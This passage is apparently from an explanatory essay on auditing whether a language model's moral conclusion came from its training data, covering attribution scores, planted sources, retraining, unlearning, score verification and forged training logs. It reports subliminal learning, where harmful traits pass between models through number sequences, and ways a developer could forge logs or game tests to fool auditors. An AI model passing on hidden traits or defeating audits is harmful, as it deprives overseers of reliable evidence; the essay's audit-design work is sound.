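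Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences did, for all 15 patterns and all five models. The difference ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The effect was also specific to each pattern. Removing a pattern's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another pattern's lowered it by only 0.3.

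Most of the influential sentences did not contain the pattern at all. The table gives the share that did, for five of the patterns.

| Pattern, with an example | Top 100 | Top 1,000 | Top 60,000 | Whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There aren't many lights") | 90.0% | 60.9% | 14.9% | 1.17% |
| Verb agreement across another noun ("A sketch of lights doesn't appear") | 71.0% | 51.5% | 34.1% | 18.30% |
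| "That" or "those" with a noun ("those horses") | 24.8% | 17.9% | 3.8% | 0.47% |
| "Ever" after "only" ("Only Bill would ever complain") | 11.4% | 6.5% | 1.0% | 0.09% |
| Reflexives after a relative clause ("actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves") | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

Direct evidence is far more common near the top of the ranking than in the corpus as a whole. But an auditor checking the top 100 sentences would find plenty of it for quantifiers after "there" and almost none for the reflexives. Across all 15 patterns, the median share of direct evidence in the top 60,000 sentences was 5.7%.

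Some of the evidence classed as indirect is close to direct. The rule for "those horses" covers only nouns on a fixed list, so a sentence with "those products" counts as indirect even though it has the same grammar. Dai and colleagues did not check a sample by hand, so they don't know how much direct evidence the rules missed. The largest losses were generally in patterns that the models had barely learned, including one that the full model got right only 31% of the time. For those patterns, removing sentences may have disrupted weak tendencies instead of a grammatical rule.

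For five patterns, removing 60,000 sentences of direct evidence did less damage than removing the indirect evidence. But between 13% and 87% of the direct evidence was still in the corpus, so this doesn't show that direct evidence matters less overall.

The general finding should carry over to moral conclusions. If models can learn a grammatical rule from sentences that don't contain it, there is no obvious reason they couldn't learn a moral claim from texts that don't make it. The figures won't carry over, because the models were small and the test sentences came from templates. The method carries over only in part, because auditors have no theory comparable to linguistics for working out which stories, laws or advice columns could help a model decide what lottery losers deserve. Linguists can explain, for example, why "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" might help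 a model with reflexives in more complicated sentences.

### Joining scattered facts

Training data can support a conclusion even more indirectly. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned language models on distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code number. Afterwards, without writing out any reasoning, a model could identify the city as Paris and use that fact to answer further questions. Models trained only on the results of individual coin tosses could also report whether the coin was biased.

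The city experiment shows why a model's answer can depend entirely on its training data even when each document has little influence. On a flat map, distances from three known cities that don't lie on one line fix a location. If the training data contain 100 distances, removing any one of them leaves 99, and the answer should still be Paris. Removing them all leaves the model with no information about the city. An auditor would find no document that states the answer and none with a high leave-one-out effect.

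Moral judgments could combine in a similar way. Training texts might describe an airline apologising to passengers it chose at random to leave an overbooked flight, a school apologising to families who lost the draw for places, and a club apologising to members who didn't get tickets. From enough cases like these, a model might learn that people who run a fair selection apologise to those who lose, even if no text states this rule or mentions medicine.

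The comparison is limited because the distances to a city all fit one location, whereas people's moral judgments conflict and may not fit any single rule. Treutlein and colleagues also found the ability unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn complex structures. But they tested models from 2024 and earlier, so those failures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

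In subliminal learning, unlike in the grammar and city experiments, even a careful reader cannot see how the training text bears on the answer. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the output so that only numbers remained, and fine-tuned a "student" model on them. The student started as a copy of the same model as the teacher, but without the trait. It named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Harmful tendencies also passed from teacher to student through numbers.

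A short calculation explains how this is possible. Let θ₀ be the parameters that both models start from, and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's parameters after a small change that gives it the trait. For any piece of text, let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs change with its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If training minimises half the squared difference between the two with a learning rate of η, one step moves the student's parameters by about ηJᵀJΔ. To see whether this is towards the teacher, take the dot product with Δ:

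$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The result is never negative, whatever the text is about. Learning to imitate the teacher's numbers therefore moves the student towards the teacher in general, including towards its preference for owls. The calculation assumes that both models have the same J, which is true only if they start from the same parameters. Consistent with this, the effect largely disappeared in the experiments when the teacher and student came from different base models.

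This matters for an audit because developers often train models on text that other models wrote. Suppose a developer uses a model that apologises readily to write mathematics solutions for a new model with the same starting parameters. The new model could become more apologetic from training on these solutions. An auditor who removed every text on regret, fairness and apology would leave the solutions in place, and would wrongly take the remaining preference for an apology as evidence that it didn't come from the data. Gradient scores could detect the effect, because they don't rely on meaning, but it might be spread thinly over thousands of solutions.

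Subliminal learning is a less plausible source for a specific argument than for a general leaning. In the experiments, models passed on preferences and tendencies, not a reasoned view about what hospitals owe to the losers of a lottery. The effect also needs closely related models, so most machine-written text on the web is unlikely to pass on traits this way. An auditor could address much of the risk by asking the developer which models wrote any training data and whether they share a starting point with the model under audit.

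### High influence without derivation

Conversely, a document can have a high score without being the source of the conclusion. It can raise the probability of the apology sentence by sharing its words or format. For example, a collection of ethics exam answers that all end with "Therefore, X owes Y an apology" could teach a model how to phrase the conclusion without providing any reason to accept it.

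Shared words do not always explain influence. In the study by Dai and colleagues, the indirect evidence shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test sentences than random text did (1.15 to 1.33 times as much on a standard measure). Removing the 60,000 other sentences with the most shared vocabulary did less damage than removing the indirect evidence. The difference in structure was larger, with influential sentences meeting a pattern's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random ones across the 11 patterns that could be compared. But influence can reflect words more strongly in other settings, as it did for the smaller model in the study by Grosse and colleagues.

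Dai and colleagues warn that when an influential document doesn't state the fact being tested, researchers often can't tell whether it is a meaningful source or noise. Even a real effect can be hard to interpret, so they checked whether effects were specific by testing each pattern after removing another pattern's evidence. In the lottery case, the auditor could score the same documents against a control sentence with similar words and form, such as "Those who run a fair lottery for a scarce medicine owe the losers a refund." Documents that rank equally high for both sentences probably supply the wording or the topic. The auditor could also remove them and see whether the preference for an apology falls more than the preference for a refund.

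Even if removing a document had a specific effect on the conclusion, that would not prove the model derived the conclusion from that document, as the April rain example shows. Suppose the corpus contains a famous article arguing that a fair lottery leaves nothing to apologise for, and a rebuttal that exposes an error in its statistics. Without the rebuttal, the article might persuade the model that no apology is owed. The model's conclusion that one is owed would then depend on the rebuttal, even though the rebuttal contains no argument for an apology.

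Resemblance to a training example is also not a reliable sign that an output was derived from it. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* compares the eight training images most similar to a generated image with the eight whose removal changed it most. In models trained on 384 images, the two sets overlapped for 272 of 1,024 generated images, compared with about 159 expected by chance.

Dai and Gifford later measured how often the most similar training image is the wrong one to credit. They removed that image's unit from the training data and checked whether the new output was still closest to it. If p₁ is the probability that it was, and p₂ is the same probability after removing a random unit, they estimate the rate of false attribution as

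$$\text{False attribution rate} \approx \frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

The rate of false attributions rose almost steadily as the training sets grew. But under the counterfactual definition used here, an attribution is false whenever other images could have taken the source's place. Some of these may be cases of production without dependence, where the model learned from the similar image but didn't need it.

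### New, independent and justified

Calling a moral conclusion new can mean several things, and each one calls for a different test:

| Meaning of "new" | How to test it | What could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| No text in the corpus states it | Search the whole corpus by wording and meaning | An inference from two essays |
| It is far in meaning from every text in the corpus | Measure the distance to the nearest passage | Nonsense |
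| The model would have reached it without a given set of texts | Retrain without the set | A habit from reward training |

The semantic novelty measure from Davydov and colleagues tests the second meaning. For mathematics problems and factual questions, they counted only correct answers so that nonsense would not score as novel. An auditor cannot filter moral answers this way because there is no agreed answer key. They also found that the prompt affects novelty, since a model's output was further from the training data when it continued 1,000 tokens of human text than when it wrote with no context. A question about 40 doses and 100 patients might likewise lead to an answer unlike anything in the corpus only because nobody had asked it before. Because their index covers only pretraining data, an idea that a model learned in fine-tuning could also look novel.

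A model's moral conclusion can corroborate a human view without being new. The best corroboration would come from a model that reaches a view philosophers have long defended, despite being trained without their work. A conclusion that nobody has stated before may be more interesting, but there is no existing view for it to corroborate.

A new conclusion can also rest on premises learned from the training data. Suppose the model learned from its data that a justified act can leave an obligation, and that the right way to meet such an obligation is to apologise. It applies these two ideas to the lottery and reaches a conclusion that appears nowhere in the corpus. A reader who gives the first idea a probability of 60% and the second 70%, and treats them as independent, should give both together 42%. If the two ideas imply the conclusion, the reader can't consistently give it less than that.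 Someone who had given it 20% has learned something useful, and can check the reasoning without knowing where it came from.

But the reader has no new reason to believe the first idea, because the model took it from the same essays the reader already knows, so its probability stays at 60%. If a model had reached that idea independently, and such models were three times as likely to endorse it if it was true as if it was false, its probability would rise to 82%. The reader could also reason in the other direction, since someone who is sure that the hospital owes the losers nothing should become less confident in at least one of the premises.

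A conclusion can also be independent of human writing without being justified. What a model learns from a textbook can be right, while a conclusion nobody taught it can be a quirk of training. For example, a model that was rewarded for apologies during training might conclude that the hospital also owes an apology to the 40 patients who received the medicine. That conclusion might appear in no document, and the model might still reach it whichever group of documents the auditor removed, but there would still be no reason to believe it.

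## Designing an audit and wording its result

Retraining a model without certain texts is the most direct way to find out whether its conclusion depends on them, but the auditor has to find those texts first and can afford few full-size runs. A practical audit therefore uses attribution scores to find candidate texts and retraining to test them. The rough costs below assume that the auditor has the whole corpus and that one full training run costs $2.75 million, as for the largest Olmo 3 model.

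| Step | Cost | What it adds | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register the query, document set and threshold | A few days' work | The auditor can't adjust the question to fit the scores | The published result answers a different question from the registered one |
| Plant known sources | Writing the texts, plus a training run that includes them | A measured miss rate | Planted sources score no higher than decoys |
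| Score documents with methods of different families | About one full training run for a gradient method on the whole corpus | Suspects that a subject search would overlook | All the methods together still miss planted sources |
| Remove the suspects and retrain a smaller model over several seeds | About $215,000 for 80 runs | The effect of the whole group | The small model never preferred the apology, or planted conclusions survive without their sources |
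| Report every method and every run | A few days' work | Other people can repeat the audit | Another team gets a different answer |

### Registering the claim and planting sources

Before seeing any scores, the auditor writes down the sentences that define the margin, the control sentence about a refund, the rule for which documents belong to S, and the limit ε. If the margin is 1.2, a limit of 0.3 would be reasonable, because a drop of that size would leave a margin of 0.9, still clearly in favor of the apology.

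The developer should also commit to a model and a corpus before learning the exact test sentences. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a developer who knows the test data can choose training data that give a model over 99% accuracy on the test but under 30% on new examples of the same kind.

An auditor can then plant sources to measure how often the search misses them. *DataDignity* used language models to write 3,537 articles about things that don't exist, discarding near-duplicates and articles whose titles might refer to something real. It trained each model on the articles but not on the test questions. It also used decoys, which keep an article's topic, name and much of its wording but delete or alter the facts that answer the questions. A method that ranks a decoy as highly as the real source is responding to the topic.

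For a moral audit, the planted texts should teach conclusions instead of facts. The auditor could invent an odd duty, for example, that anyone who cancels a public auction owes the bidders a meal. One essay might state this duty outright. A second invented duty could be spread across 40 texts that each hint at it, and a third could be implied only by two texts together. Decoys would discuss cancelled auctions without mentioning a meal. A planted text counts as a source only if a model trained with it accepts the duty and a model trained without it doesn't.

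If the search finds the sources of all 60 planted duties, the auditor can be 95% confident that the search's miss rate is below 5%. If it misses three, the upper limit rises to about 12%. Both limits apply only to real sources that are as easy to find as the planted ones. An auditor who knows the search methods may write texts that those methods find easily, so someone else should write them.

It also matters when in training the planted texts appear. *DataDignity* trained finished models on the articles for three extra passes, whereas a real source may have appeared only once, early in pretraining. To reproduce those conditions, the developer would have to scatter the planted texts through the original corpus, and few developers would want to release a model that had learned 60 invented duties. The realistic alternative is to plant the texts in the training data of the smaller models used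 for retraining.

### Retraining a smaller model

The auditor begins with the documents that fit the registered rule, then adds every document that a keyword search, an embedding search or a gradient method ranks highly. Using all three is safer because these methods often rank different documents highly. Some irrelevant documents will be included, but removing a few thousand of them does little harm, and the auditor can check this by removing random documents of the same total length.

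If training cost is proportional to parameters times tokens, training a 1-billion-parameter model on a thirty-second of the data costs about $2,700. Forty pairs of runs, each pair sharing a seed, would cost about $215,000, compared with $220 million at full size.

If the corpus is shrunk, however, the small model may never learn the conclusion. If 40 documents could each have taught it, a random thirty-second of the corpus contains only one or two of them. The auditor could keep all the relevant documents and sample only the rest, but then writing about apology would be up to 32 times as common as it was for the large model. A small model may also fail to combine two ideas that a large one can. Repeating the experiment at two or three sizes would show whether the effect of removing the documents changes with scale, but the auditor would still have to assume that the trend continues to the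 full-size model.

### The dilemma of removal

Removing only the texts that say lottery losers deserve an apology leaves other texts that can supply the same conclusion. But if the auditor removes everything that bears on fairness, regret and apology, the model may no longer understand the question, and its failure to recommend an apology would then be very weak evidence that it had learned the conclusion from those texts.

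An audit can deal with this by removing data in stages and testing comprehension at each stage. The comprehension questions should require the same concepts as the disputed conclusion without asking about the conclusion itself. For example, the model might have to choose which of two remarks is an apology, or say whether someone who carelessly breaks a neighbour's window should apologise. The table gives invented results for two-option questions, where guessing scores 50%.

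| Texts removed so far | Comprehension | Margin for the apology |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 1.2 |
| Texts that state the conclusion | 96% | 1.2 |
| Also texts on moral residue | 95% | 1.1 |
| Also texts on medical rationing | 93% | 1.1 |
| Also texts in which people apologise without being at fault | 88% | 0.2 |
| Also every other text that mentions an apology | 51% | 0.0 |

The last row is uninformative because the model is guessing. In the row above it, the model still mostly understands apologies but has nearly lost its preference, so the conclusion seems to depend on examples of people apologising when they did nothing wrong. The refund sentence can show whether the removal had this specific effect or just damaged moral reasoning in general.

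The conclusion survived the removal of the philosophical and medical writing, but how much that proves depends on how many substitutes the search missed. Suppose it is equally likely that the model learned the conclusion from 40 documents, each with a 20% chance of teaching it, and that it would have reached the conclusion without any of them. The auditor removes every one of the 40 that the search finds, and retrained models still reach the conclusion. The probability that the model didn't need the documents is then:

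| Documents the search missed | After one run | After five runs, all reaching the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 50% | 52% |
| 4 | 63% | 93% |
| 1 | 83% | Over 99.9% |

Extra runs hardly help while many substitutes remain but help a great deal once few are left, so the auditor should spend money on reducing the miss rate before spending it on more seeds.

Even in the best case, if the model still reaches the conclusion after the literature is removed, this shows only that it can do so from the remaining data. That supports the claim that its agreement is independent of the removed literature. It doesn't show that the model reached the conclusion by reasoning, because everyday examples of apology could have taught it the answer.

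The auditor can't escape the dilemma by replacing all the writing on apology with a short glossary meant to be neutral, because the glossary has to define an apology. Defining it as something people offer for wrongs favours the view that a fair lottery requires none, while defining it as something they offer for disappointments favours the opposite view.

### When unlearning can replace retraining

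Staged removal requires training many models, so an auditor may prefer to remove each group's influence from the finished model. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes exact unlearning, which removes the chosen data completely, from inexact unlearning, which aims for similar outputs with much less computation.

The best-known exact unlearning method divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their outputs. To remove a document's influence, the developer retrains only the model for its shard. This works well for one document but saves little retraining for a theme. If 40 documents on the theme are spread at random over 20 shards, about 17 of the shards contain at least one. The developer also has to adopt the design before training, as with image ensembles whose members can be switched off.

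For some simple models, forgetting after training can be exact too. For example, the estimate that minimises squared loss for the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30 is their mean, 10. Forgetting 30 gives (5 × 10 − 30)/4 = 5, the mean of the other four. This calculation needs only the old mean, the count and the number to forget. Xie, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, prove guarantees for a more general method that uses the finished estimate, the data to forget and a small sample of the rest. Their strongest results are for squared loss, but language models use a different loss and have many minima.

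For neural networks, experiments must test how well a substitute for retraining works. When Murata and colleagues swapped one forgetting procedure for another in their image model, agreement with retraining about the most influential class fell from 72.7% to 61.9%. In their test on artistic styles, even the retrained models started from the same pretrained image model, so the comparison did not cover what that model had already learned about a style. They state that their method is not a certified way to delete data.

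Incomplete forgetting is a particular concern in an audit, because a conclusion that survives it looks independent of the data. Unlearning is a screening tool until it has made planted duties disappear and has matched retraining on several groups like the ones under audit, after which it can reasonably replace retraining. Murata and colleagues needed about 1/120 as many training steps to forget a class as to retrain without it. At that rate, testing all 1,023 combinations of ten themes would take about as much computation as 8.5 full training runs, and the auditor could then retrain without the few combinations that matter most.

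### Checking someone else's scores

Often the only party able to compute the scores has a stake in them. A developer advertising a model's original moral insight wants low scores, while a publisher seeking payment for its texts wants high ones. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) describes a company that pays data contributors in proportion to their scores and could halve its bill by secretly halving every score.

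In one protocol, a "prover" with a lot of computing power calculates linear scores, like those of a datamodel, and a "verifier" with much less computing power checks them. Both start from an agreed training set, model design and training procedure.

1. The verifier sends the prover a list of random subsets of the data, with a random seed for each, and secretly marks some of them for checking.
2. The prover trains a model on every subset, computes the attribution scores and sends everything back.
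3. The verifier retrains the marked models and stops if any differs from the prover's version.
4. The verifier estimates how well the scores predict the models' outputs, and stops if the best possible linear scores would do noticeably better.

The last comparison is necessary because a low prediction error doesn't prove that the scores are honest. Halved scores might have an error of 0.22, which looks acceptable until the verifier learns that 0.022 was possible. The verifier can estimate the lowest possible error without finding the best scores, by comparing models trained on overlapping subsets. If ρ measures the overlap, from 0 for unrelated subsets to 1 for identical ones, the average product of the two models' outputs is

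$$W_0 + \rho W_1 + \rho^2 W_2 + \rho^3 W_3 + \dots$$

Here W₀ comes from the average output, W₁ is the variation due to single documents, W₂ is the variation due to pairs, and so on. Measurements at a few values of ρ separate W₁ from the later terms, whose sum is the error that no linear scores can avoid.

Let γ be the excess error that the verifier tolerates and β the accepted risk of a wrong outcome. The verifier accepts near-optimal scores from an honest prover with probability at least 1 − β. If the prover cheats, the probability that the verifier accepts scores with excess error above γ is at most β, even if the prover has unlimited computing power. The number of training runs the verifier needs grows in proportion to log(1/β)/γ², however large the dataset is. With γ = 0.01 and β = 0.05, and ignoring constant factors, the verifier needs about 30,000 runs and the prover about 3 million.

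This is an advance for anyone who has to trust another party's scores. But it verifies only the computation of the attribution scores, so it can't show that the model did not learn its conclusion from the data. Suppose the model learned its conclusion from ten copies of a blog comment. The best linear score for each copy is about 0.002, so an honest prover would report ten scores near zero, and the verifier would be right to accept them.

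The guarantee also concerns total error, so a developer could hide one document's effect. If a coin toss decides whether each document is in a subset, changing an essay's true effect of 0.2 to zero adds only (0.2/2)² = 0.01 to the mean squared error, which is within the tolerance. To catch a hidden effect of 0.02, the verifier would have to set γ to 0.0001, which takes about 300 million runs. Registration is still necessary because a developer who tried ten queries could submit only the most favorable one for verification.

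### Forged training records

The protocol assumes that the developer trained the released model on the dataset provided, but the developer may have used a different one. Thudi and colleagues showed that an auditor can't check this from the final parameters, because different datasets can produce practically the same ones.

A training log would not solve this, because a developer could forge one. The log contains the model saved at each step and the batch of data that produced the next one, so a checker can repeat the steps. The checker has to allow small discrepancies, because different hardware gives slightly different results. A developer who wanted to hide an essay could therefore keep the saved models and replace each batch that contained it with one that produces nearly the same next model. Thudi and colleagues found such replacements for standard models and datasets by trying many random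 batches.

Later researchers think this forgery is easier to catch than it first appeared. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the discrepancies that hardware causes, including in transformers. Existing forgeries left errors often several orders of magnitude larger, so a checker with a strict error limit would detect them. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, proved that, under certain conditions, data points that can imitate another point's gradient are extremely rare. A forger would need unnatural data, which statistical tests could in principle detect.

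This argument doesn't cover the exact copies that a text corpus contains. The blog comment and its mirror have the same gradient, so a developer could swap one for the other in the log with no error. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes choosing batches with publicly verifiable randomness and flagging data that imitate the removed item too closely. For a certificate, this swap is harmless as long as S includes both copies.

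These defences make a complete log worth having, but someone has to provide it. The log is also good evidence only if it starts from random parameters, because a log that starts from a pretrained model omits the data used to train that model.

### Sources the auditor cannot see

An outside auditor can usually make claims only about the part of the corpus that the developer discloses. Even full disclosure would not be enough if another language model wrote some of the text. Suppose an essay on moral residue shaped a teacher model, and the teacher then wrote advice for a student model to train on. The student's corpus doesn't contain the essay, but the essay may still have influenced the student through the advice.

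An auditor could at least try to find out which model was the teacher. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, SCOUT, that does this from the student's answers alone. SCOUT replaces words with their grammatical categories and counts sequences of three to five categories. It then tests whether the student's pattern is unusually close to that of one candidate teacher. In one test, the students were 12 public models that other groups had made by further training two models already trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. SCOUT still correctly identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher for all 12.

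SCOUT did no better than chance at identifying a student model's original teacher by the end of training on a second teacher. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned 18 students on 1,000 answers from a new teacher, then removed that teacher from the list of candidates to see whether SCOUT could still find the original one. It succeeded for all 18 students after 2% of the new training, but for only six at the end, the number expected from guessing among the three remaining candidates. Jang and colleagues warn that "non-detection does not establish non-use", and they prove that if two training histories produce the same outputs, no auditor who sees only outputs can do better than chance at telling them apart.

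Even if the auditor correctly identifies the teacher, this shows only whose style the student picked up. To trace an idea further back, the auditor would need the teacher's training data, and perhaps that of the teacher's own teacher.

### Three ways to word the result

The wording of the result should match the test that the auditor ran. The following statement is too strong:

> The model worked out for itself that the hospital owes the losers an apology.

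To support the claim that a model's moral conclusion was not learned from its data, an auditor would need complete records for every training stage and for every model that wrote training text. The auditor would also have to show that the model did not learn the conclusion from anything in those records, while leaving it enough data to understand the question, and no existing method can do this.

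A narrower statement limits the claim to certain texts:

> The model did not learn this conclusion from writing on moral residue or medical rationing.

The claim that a model "did not learn this conclusion from" the relevant texts in its data requires retraining at full size, a search that misses almost none of those texts, and coverage of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It also requires evidence about the original training run, because the model may have learned the conclusion from an essay even if it would have reached it without that essay. Changing the wording to "would have reached this conclusion without" those texts removes the need for evidence about the original run, but the other requirements remain.

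With the procedure described here, and the invented figures used above, an auditor could support this:

> Registered searches found pretraining texts on moral residue and medical rationing. In 40 pairs of 1-billion-parameter models, removing these texts lowered the margin for an apology from 1.2 to 1.1. The 95% interval for the fall was −0.04 to 0.24, within the registered limit of 0.3. Comprehension fell from 96% to 93%. The searches missed 3 of 60 planted sources. The margin fell to 0.2 when texts in which people apologise without being at fault were also removed. The audit did not cover the full-size model, later training stages or the sources behind machine-written text.

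The evidence for this statement is the registered plan, the planted-source results, the list of removed documents and the margins from every run, including the unfavorable ones.
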